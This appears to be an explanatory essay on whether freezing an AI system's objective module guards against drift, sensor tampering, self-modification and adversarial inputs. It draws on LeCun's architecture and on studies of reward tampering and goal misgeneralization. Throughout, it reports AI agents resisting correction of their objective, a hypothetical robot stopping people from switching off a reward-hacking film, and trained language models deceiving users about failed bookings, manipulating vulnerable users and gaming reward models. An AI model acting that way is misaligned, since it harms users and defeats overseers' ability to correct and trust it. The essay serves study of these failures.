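# Does freezing an AI system's objective protect it if its inputs can be manipulated?

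## What is frozen when an AI system's objective is frozen?

Many designs for autonomous AI systems contain an objective module, a component that turns a description of the situation into a single number. The rest of the system learns, or searches for, actions that raise the number if it is a reward or lower it if it is a cost. Engineers freeze the module by preventing training from changing its code and its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) while everything around it keeps learning. Developers of language models often do something similar when they train a model against a fixed reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

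A system that keeps retraining its own objective might end up with a different one. Freezing the module that scores inputs prevents this, because the module always gives the same input the same score. But the designers care about the world, and the module receives only numbers from sensors or from another part of the system. Whether freezing protects the objective therefore depends on how the state of the world is converted into those numbers.

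### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) is a prominent proposal for an agent built around a frozen objective. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, describes the agent as a set of connected modules and sketches how they might fit together.

A perception module contains an encoder, a network that turns raw sensor data $x$ into a vector $z$. This vector is the latent state, the agent's estimate of the current state of the world. A learned world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. An actor proposes the actions. A cost module assigns each state a number that LeCun calls energy and describes as "discomfort". The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task.

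When the agent plans, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores each state and adds up the scores. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. The actor uses this to adjust the actions until it finds a sequence with a low cost. The agent then carries out the first action, takes a new reading from its sensors and plans again. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control and have used it for decades.

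LeCun also describes a faster mode, in which a policy maps the latent state directly to an action. The agent trains this policy to imitate the planner's choices. The policy chooses actions without using the cost module, so a frozen cost affects those actions only through the policy's training.

The cost itself is a weighted sum:

$$C(z) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(z) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(z)$$

The $IC_i$ are the intrinsic costs, which are hard-wired. For a robot they might register force overloads, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests drives toward standing up, curiosity, human company and praise, and a term that lowers the cost when the robot perceives joy in people nearby. The $TC_j$ make up the critic, a trainable part that predicts future intrinsic cost so that the planner doesn't have to simulate far ahead. The agent stores past states in memory with the intrinsic cost at each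 moment. Training then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output for an old state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that costs of this kind are mathematically equivalent to the rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to get a high score. It suggests that LeCun uses unusual vocabulary to stress that the agent's values come from a built-in drive, like pain or hunger, and not from a human supervisor who gives out rewards.

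LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He adds in parentheses that it must also be closed to external modification, which is a much more demanding requirement. An engineer can exclude a set of weights from training with a line or two of code. Preventing every other process, including the agent's own actions, from changing the file that holds those weights is a security problem, and a hard one if the agent is capable.

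The objective is also not fully frozen, because the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ in the equation and changes them from task to task. The weighted sum of the intrinsic terms can therefore change even though each term is immutable. If a configurator learned to set one drive's weight close to zero, that drive would have almost no effect on the sum, yet every $IC_i$ would be unchanged. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary of the design that appeared a few months before the paper, lists how to build and train the configurator among its open questions.

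LeCun's later presentations emphasize safety. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, divides the objective into a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, and guardrail objectives, defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies the guardrails to every state along the predicted path and at every level of a hierarchical plan. LeCun concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

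He contrasts this with language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks toward zero as answers get longer. The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that later tokens never correct earlier ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the formula is weak support for preferring guardrails.

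LeCun's proposed guardrails vary a lot in how hard they are to program. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports a LinkedIn post from August 2025 in which LeCun names empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. A programmer with a reliable detector of people could come close to writing the arm rule by hand, but nobody can do that for empathy.

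LeCun conceded in a 2026 interview that the cost function may be badly designed and that the world model may predict inaccurately, according to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* on the Chinese-language news site 鉅亨網. He argued that engineers can find and fix such failures, unlike the hallucinations of language models. His concession considerably narrows the claim that the system is "safe by construction". The construction can rule out plans whose *predicted* states the guardrails score badly, but only if the planner treats guardrails as limits that no plan may cross. If they are terms in a sum, as in the 2022 equation, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them.

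LeCun now pursues this program at Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta in late 2025. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). It lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties of the systems it wants to build. In September 2026 its vice president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to a TechCrunch report cited in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The concrete result that 鉅亨網 highlights is LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter system with a 96% success rate on control tasks such as Push-T. This is progress on the world model, but it doesn't show how to write an intrinsic cost that captures human welfare.

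### A frozen classifier in the cost module

A battery gauge is enough to measure "hunger". No gauge or known formula exists for a social term like joy in nearby humans, so a builder would probably train a neural network on human judgments.

Suppose the robot has a camera and a microphone. The builder lets it move around more or less at random and records what it picks up. Paid raters then go through the video and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

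- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are the humans nearby experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in human company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

The builder combines the answers into a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain, and trains a network to predict this average from any frame. Its output is a rough score of how well the people around the robot are doing. The builder then freezes the network's weights, flips the sign of its output so that a high score means a low cost, and places the network in the cost module next to the terms for physical damage and curiosity.

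The word "immutable" now has a precise meaning, and a modest one. The weights will stay as they were on the day training ended. What they encode is a generalization from some thousands of frames, recorded while the robot could do very little, and the robot will later apply it to situations that no rater ever saw. A planner that searches hard for low cost may also find inputs that fool the classifier. (LeCun's cost module takes its input from perception or the world model, so the classifier might have to read latent states instead of camera frames, which changes the problem somewhat.)

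### From the world to the score

The notation for the whole arrangement follows Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a formal study of how agents might interfere with their own rewards. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $o$ the input that the objective module receives, and $R$ the module:

$$s \;\longrightarrow\; o = O(s;\theta_O) \;\longrightarrow\; R(o;\theta_R)$$

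$O$ is the observation function. For the robot, it covers the camera, the cable, the software that reads the camera, and anything in front of the lens. The parameter $\theta_O$ stands for whatever could vary in these, such as a bug in the software or a strip of tape on the lens. The parameter $\theta_R$ stands for the module's code and weights.

Freezing fixes $\theta_R$ and nothing else. It follows that two identical inputs always get identical scores. Nothing similar follows for states of the world, because the score of a state is $R(O(s;\theta_O);\theta_R)$ and $\theta_O$ is still free to change. Take a room full of cheerful people, $s_1$, and an empty room, $s_2$. Suppose the link changes from $\theta_O$ to $\theta_O'$ in such a way that

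$$O(s_2;\theta_O') = O(s_1;\theta_O).$$

The frozen module must now give the empty room the same score as the cheerful one, because freezing ensures that the same input always gets the same score.

The designers' intended objective is a score $R^*(s)$ that depends on the world itself. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction between the intended reward and the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. Freezing does not make the two agree, and it preserves any disagreement that exists at the start.

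The two links also differ in how easily engineers can test them. A reward function takes a concrete string of bits, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so anyone can query it with any input they like. The observation function takes a state of the world, which engineers can't set at will. They can run a frozen classifier on a million test videos before deployment, but they have no comparable way to try out every arrangement of matter in front of its camera.

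While the agent compares plans, the module's input comes from the world model's predictions, because the events have not happened yet. A wrong prediction can therefore give a bad plan a good score, even if every sensor works perfectly.

### Four threats, and where they blur

Drift happens when continued training changes $\theta_R$. The robot's builder might keep updating the classifier on new ratings until it rewards something nobody chose. Drift also includes changes in what other parts of the agent, such as the critic and the policy, learn from the objective. Those parts keep training even when the objective module is frozen.

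An adversarial input leaves both parameters as the designers set them. It is an unusual $o$ that the module scores very differently from how they intended. For example, an odd texture in a video frame could send the classifier's joy score to its maximum. Such inputs are usually found by an optimization process, and in a planning agent the planner is one such process.

In sensor tampering, the agent changes $\theta_O$. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function, and define it as pushing the link between world and input outside its intended range of variation. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera picks up, but this isn't tampering because the change is within the intended range. Their example of tampering is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at the destination,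 and stops driving.

Finally, in self-modification, the agent acts on the module itself, either changing $\theta_R$ by its own actions or bypassing $R$ and supplying the score some other way. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write one, and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. Freezing in the ordinary sense does not prevent this, because the change does not come through training.

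Which of these categories a case falls into depends on how one defines the state $s$. Consider a robot that holds a photograph of smiling people in front of its camera. If $s$ means the complete physical state, including the photograph, then the camera is working normally because it still shows whatever is in front of it. In that case $\theta_O$ has not changed, and the classifier has misjudged an odd input. If $s$ means only the features that matter for the task, such as whether anyone in the room is happy, then the link between those features and the input has broken, and the robot has tampered with its sensor. Everitt and colleagues choose the task-relevant reading because otherwise many obvious cases of tampering would not count. This reading is more useful, but it means that nobody can identify sensor tampering from the hardware alone, without also knowing what the designers wanted the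 input to represent.

Drift and self-modification overlap when a module learns from human feedback that the agent influences, because training changes the module but the agent steers the change. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the reward function. A similar overlap occurs if an encoder sits between the camera and the objective module, because ordinary training of the encoder then changes $\theta_O$ even though the agent has done nothing to its sensors.

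Some failures need no tampering. The robot could keep people drugged and grateful, so that they smile and praise it all day. The camera would record the scene correctly, and the classifier might well score it just as its training implies. The failure would arise because the raters' five questions were a poor stand-in for human welfare. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special case of gaming a badly specified reward, and they leave open how to specify a good one.

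### Rocks and diamonds

To study these failures precisely, Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld, a board of square cells on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time. The board holds one diamond, three rocks and a marked goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it from an adjacent cell. Its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area and keep rocks out, and at each time step $t$ it receives the reward

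$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in goal area}) - (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The agent maximizes the expected sum of these rewards over an episode. A diamond in the goal area earns one point for every time step it stays there, so the agent earns more by getting it there sooner. A rock in the goal area with the diamond cancels that point, and having all four objects there would earn −2 per step.

In this plain version, the reward depends directly on the true positions of the objects. Because there is no camera to fool and the formula never changes, the agent can score well only by doing the task. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that designers can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues relax this assumption by adding special tiles to the board. Some tiles let the agent alter the coefficients in the formula,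 which corresponds to changing $\theta_R$. Others add fake diamonds to the agent's field of view, which corresponds to changing $\theta_O$. The agent can use these to collect extra reward while the formula for counting diamonds stays exactly as its designers wrote it.

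## Does freezing keep the system's goals from drifting during training?

Freezing prevents two kinds of drift. One comes from gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in many small steps. Freezing excludes the objective module from these adjustments, so the robot's joy classifier stays the same while the other parts learn.

The other kind is feedback tampering, Everitt and colleagues' term for an agent's influence over the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. This is possible only while the objective is still being learned, so the agent can't change a frozen module by changing the feedback people give.

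### Why an agent would steer its own objective

If an agent's final score depends on whichever objective it has learned by the end, it can score well by learning an easy one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice. If the parent answers "banker", the child adopts a reward function $R_B$ that gives a reward of 10. If the parent answers "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which gives only 1 because that career is harder. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".

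An agent in this position picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h),$$

where $h$ is a history of actions and observations and $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent ends up with reward function $R$ after that history. The agent's actions affect $h$, and $h$ determines both how well the agent does and which function does the scoring. The child therefore asks the mother.

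Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward function:

| | Scored by $R_B$ | Scored by $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher under both reward functions. But the child still asks the mother, because that choice is then scored by $R_B$ and yields 9, while asking the father is scored by $R_D$ and yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can shift the reward function that it expects to learn. They prove that the reward functions of every riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent chooses a policy that is sure to do worse under every reward function it might learn.

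An agent can also gain by refusing to learn. In a small gridworld, a robot can walk to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and each step costs 0.1. Both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the robot can predict this. Until it asks, its objective is an even mixture of two reward functions, one for reaching the money and one for reaching the stethoscope. The trained robot avoids both parents and takes the money, for a nominal score of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. It earns −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which both parents would have endorsed, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

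Freezing the objective removes the incentive in these examples, because $P(R \mid h)$ equals 1 for a single $R$ whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't influence which $R$ scores it.

Training language models on their users' ratings creates a related incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users would reward it. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed out of the user's sight, it learned to lie that the booking had gone through. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from cues about their character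 and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried partly backfired. Adding safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training set in some runs, barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

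Other language models played all the users, and the training changed only the assistant, so the rule that turned a conversation into a rating did not drift. The assistant learned to change what the simulated users believed and did. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to influence raters. It is weaker evidence that freezing would help, because a reward model trained on the same ratings and then frozen might well have learned to give high scores to the same lies.

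The timing of the freeze also matters. Developers commonly sample answers from a language model, ask raters to compare them, train a reward model on the comparisons, freeze it, and then train the original language model against it. By the time of the freeze, the language model has already supplied the answers that the reward model learned from. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model to exploit this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to produce either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, preferred the good answers. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did.

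The raters' choices were consistent with liking either the quality or the keyword, so the reward model rewarded both. Training against it raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. Hahm and colleagues got smaller versions of the effect with brand promotion, political propaganda and self-preservation by having the model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Four reward models from other developers scored answers without the keyword higher when quality was similar, but using them still increased the keyword's frequency because this model's good answers were the ones that contained it. An independent evaluator that never changes would not have solved the problem either. Hahm and colleagues induced the behavior on purpose and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

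### A correct score can teach the wrong goal

Even if the frozen module is correct in every situation, the policy trained on it can learn a different goal. Training selects for behavior that scored well in the situations that came up, rather than copying the module's formula into the policy. Several different goals may produce that behavior during training but can lead to different behavior later. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the objective it was trained on.

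The classic demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward function never changed and was correct on every level, but during training "go right" and "get the coin" had been equally good ways to earn the reward.

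Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent heading right often bumps into the coin by accident. The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they randomized the coin's position in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the experimenters knew which feature to vary, whereas the builder of a household robot would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training, such as the furniture or the raters' accents, the robot might mistake for the goal.

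Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calculated how rare the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one must be for training to end with a policy that pursues the wrong one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal loses the agent reward, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops at a policy within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the wrong-goal policy. If pursuing the wrong goal can lose the agent more than $C$ on each of a larger share $\beta$ of levels after deployment, the same policy can fall more than $\beta C$ short of the best.

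The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, and it occurred in the experiments. In two of three maze games, agents pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze, the adversary will soon give it mazes where it misses the cheese. In theory, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal by this standard is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen. In practice, the method usually beat ordinary training. The strongest adversary, which the researchers gave each level's exact best score, prevented the failure at every nonzero $\alpha$ they tried. When that adversary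 estimated the best scores from experience instead, the method did worse than ordinary training in one of the three games. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare situations the adversary looks for. A hand-written rule about coins meets that condition, but the robot's classifier probably doesn't.

Researchers have constructed an extreme version of the same failure in a language model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model two personas. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions under B fell from 0.40 to 0, because training had selected the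 Alice persona, which refused those questions.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a version that continual training on new data does not fix. After training on tasks marked 2025, the model underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. Ordinary models are unlikely to contain such neat personas, but the experiment shows that a fixed and accurate reward can improve behavior where it is applied while damaging it elsewhere.

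### The critic has its own blind spots

LeCun's planner avoids some of this because it scores predicted states directly with the frozen cost module. But it relies on the trained critic for anything further ahead than it can simulate. Even if the cost module is perfect, the critic has to extrapolate when a plan leads to states unlike those it was trained on.

Planning makes wrong guesses more harmful. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 unusual plans, each with a true future cost of 5, and the critic mistakenly rates one of them at 1. The planner will pick that one. The more widely an agent searches, the more likely it is to find such a mistake, and an agent able to invent new technology could search among actions with no precedent. The frozen cost module will register the harm once it happens, and the critic will then learn from it. That works well for a spilled drink, but it doesn't help if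 the harm is irreversible or if the agent has already spent an hour acting on the mistake while holding a knife.

Langosco and colleagues found such an error in a critic trained on CoinRun. They compared the values it gave to 950 images from different points in the game's levels, with and without the coin. The values were high near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to the spot just in front of the wall, but the policy ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases where it got there. Although both were trained with the same correct reward function, the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

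### Fixing errors and keeping them

Freezing an objective also preserves its mistakes, such as omitting any aspect of human welfare that the raters' five questions didn't cover. This is the main argument for an objective that people can correct.

Everitt and colleagues add a user to their rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that favors rocks, and walking past the user resets the function to favor diamonds. One type of agent judges plans by its current reward function and accounts for how a changed function would alter its later actions. It avoids the user and gathers rocks, because the correction would make it stop gathering the rocks it currently values. Another type also judges plans by its current function, but plans as though that function will govern all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers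 diamonds. However, it also has no reason to protect a good objective from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two types depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

However, whatever lets people correct an objective may also let the agent corrupt it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which humans can modify while the agent runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Ruling out rigging isn't enough either. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its designers want to reward it for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards for the two sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of ending up with "white wins" as its objective is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing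 on purpose is much easier than winning.

They therefore propose a stricter standard, uninfluenceable learning, which requires the objective to depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter. An instruction to maximize whatever reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago meets the standard. The instruction fails if the envelope will be filled an hour from now, because the agent can fill it in itself. The designers could fix this by asking instead for what someone *would* have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still write in the real envelope, but it would gain nothing.

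This design would combine learning with protection, but its designers would have to build an agent that accurately predicts what people would have written. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that infers people's wishes directly from their feedback, and point out that its designers must specify in advance how feedback relates to wishes. If they assume that people are roughly rational, the agent will misinterpret feedback from anyone it has manipulated. Both designs also leave the agent with a reason to find out what people want, and it might do so by interrogating them forcefully.

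Developers of language models use a simpler correction, periodically retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator and a policy that keep adapting to each other may end up with the same blind spots. They present this as part of a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed, since retraining can also reduce a model's exploitation of its evaluator. Hahm and colleagues retrained their reward model over five rounds. The keyword still quickly came to dominate the answers in the first three rounds, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then nearly all the newly sampled answers contained "AI", so the new comparisons no longer favored it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

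A developer could freeze the module during operation and let people revise it between runs, using feedback on material that the agent did not produce. This would remove much of the agent's influence, but it would not automatically correct what the agent had already learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain shape and color in mazes. They trained most of the agents on one target and then on another. When they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new target lacked. If that holds for larger systems, a developer who repairs a faulty objective module may also have to retrain the critic and the policy from a point before they learned from the fault.

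## Can an optimizer find inputs that a frozen evaluator misjudges?

A developer can repair a faulty objective module only after noticing the fault. A fault in a neural network module may be very hard to notice, because the network can score nearly every ordinary input sensibly and still give absurd scores to a few strange ones. Testers may never come across those inputs, but a system that searches for high scores is much more likely to find them, and its objective gives it no reason to discard them.

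Researchers have known about such adversarial inputs for more than a decade, mainly from work on image classifiers. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) optimized a mosaic of colored blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. Freezing a classifier does not remove inputs like this one. If anything, it makes them easier to find, because the same input always gets the same score.

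### Why accuracy on ordinary inputs isn't enough

Suppose that the sensors work properly, so that each input $o$ shows the true state $s$. The module's score is then the intended score plus an error:

$$R(o) = R^*(s) + \varepsilon(o)$$

A test on randomly chosen inputs measures how large $\varepsilon$ usually is, but an optimizer looks for the input with the highest $R(o)$. That value can be high either because the state is good or because a large error raises it.

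The harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose intended scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$. If an input scores $r$ points above average, then on average $r\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of those points come from error. If $\tau$ is half of $\sigma$, error accounts for one fifth of the points, so a harder search still finds much better states.

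Suppose instead that the error is negligible except on one input in 100,000, and that these rare inputs score higher than any real situation could. A test on 1,000 random inputs would miss the problem 99% of the time. A search through a million inputs would almost certainly find one of these inputs and select it.

The household robot with the frozen joy classifier could run into this problem. The classifier's only input is video frames, so films of happy people also raise its score, and the robot may learn to watch them. It may then learn to make its own films and, while trying out the settings of a film-editing program, find that certain textures push the score far above any that real people produced. It would then play the textured film on a loop. The classifier extrapolates badly to images unlike any that the raters scored, even though its weights have not changed and the camera is recording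 correctly.

This seems harmless until someone wants to switch the film off, which gives the robot a reason to stop them. There is no easy patch either. The builder could add the textured film to the training data and train a new classifier, but the new one would probably have errors elsewhere, and the robot would search for those in turn. (If the classifier read latent states instead of frames, the robot would need a film with the right effect on the encoder, which might discard odd textures or have weaknesses of its own.)

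### Reward models that prefer gibberish

Reward models for language are a convenient test case because researchers can query them with any text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two of them. One is built on Meta's Llama and had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The other is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Zhang and colleagues wanted text that a frozen reward model would score highly but any reader would recognize as gibberish. They had a language model answer ordinary user prompts, then used a fixed substitution to replace each answer's tokens with unrelated ones. The reward model scored the garbled text, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise that score. The method needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

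They tried two substitutions, one that reinterpreted the tokens in another model's vocabulary and one that shuffled the vocabulary at random. They then tested the results on 100 new prompts, with eight texts per prompt. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of texts that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
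| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Optimized gibberish, other vocabulary | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimized gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points and gave 43.75 to a jumble of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages.

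The low scores for random tokens rule out the simplest explanation, that the reward models overrate anything unfamiliar. Before optimization, the shuffled text averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, even lower than random tokens. The search found rare patterns that score highly.

They can also be fragile. With the other-vocabulary substitution, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the texts from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7, so a tester who tried only the shorter versions would have seen nothing alarming.

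Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment to produce gibberish. The substitution made readable output nearly impossible, and they switched off the penalty that developers usually apply to keep a model's answers close to those it gave before training. The results therefore show that such inputs exist and that a standard training method can find them, but not that ordinary training would end in gibberish. A developer would notice gibberish immediately, so errors in readable text, which are easier to miss, are more worrying.

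### High rewards for wrong solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for the readable kind of error in process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, using a frozen process reward model as the only source of reward.

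With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the language model never solved more than 3–4% of the problems correctly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by rewording the trained model's solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the language model before training, so about 43% of the gain had come from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but evidently not because the answers were correct.

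The model trained against Qwen's evaluator learned to answer every problem with only one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. The evaluator rewarded this because it had learned to locate the first wrong step in a solution, and the sentence contains none. Arguably the evaluator judged the sentence correctly, and the mistake was using an error detector to measure progress.

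The language model was small and might have solved few of these problems under any reward, so its low accuracy alone is weak evidence that the evaluator misjudged its answers. The large rise in reward while accuracy stayed near zero is stronger evidence.

Qwen's evaluator had looked like the most robust of the group in an earlier test. In that test, Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for strings of tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions, then tried the strings on eight new problems. Strings of 100 tokens raised the average reward given by Skywork's small model from 0.305 to 0.924. The average from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the average from Qwen's evaluator fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's average fell because its evaluator scores a solution by its worst step, so a string that improves one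 step's score can push another step's score below it.

But the same evaluator then gave the maximum score to a response that promised a solution without providing one. The direct search could only add tokens to an existing flawed solution, while the trained language model could write any text. Resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

### Vision models as robot rewards

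A robot's objective has to work from images, and researchers have used frozen networks as judges for this too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures and video. They gave it a video of a robot attempting a task and a description of the task, asked whether the attempt had succeeded, and used the answer as the robot's reward.

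In a simulated assembly task, the robot arm collected more and more of this reward over five training runs but never completed the task. The vision-language model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the part it was supposed to put in place.

This failure did not depend on exotic textures. In clips from demonstrations of another task, which involved moving a can, the vision-language model recognized every success but also approved 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished. When errors are this frequent, the robot can exploit them without much searching, by repeating whatever earned a reward.

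### Plans that succeed only in prediction

In the experiments so far, training was what found the errors. In LeCun's design, the planner can find them too.

Researchers usually test such planners with a goal image in place of drives like hunger or joy. The encoder turns a picture of the desired scene into a latent state, $z_g$, and $\hat z_{t+H}$ is the state that the world model predicts after a sequence of $H$ actions, $\mathbf a$. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, write the cost that the planner minimizes as the squared distance between the predicted state and the goal:

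$$C(\mathbf a) = \lVert \hat z_{t+H}(\mathbf a) - z_g \rVert^2$$

The encoder, the world model and the distance formula stay fixed during planning, and only the actions vary. One popular search, the cross-entropy method, starts by sampling a few hundred action sequences at random. It keeps those for which the formula gives the smallest distance, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats.

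Tian and colleagues asked how often this search ends in an adversarial example, which they define as a plan that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when carried out. They tested three published world models, including LeWorldModel, by running the planner for 30 rounds and executing its current plan in a simulator after each round.

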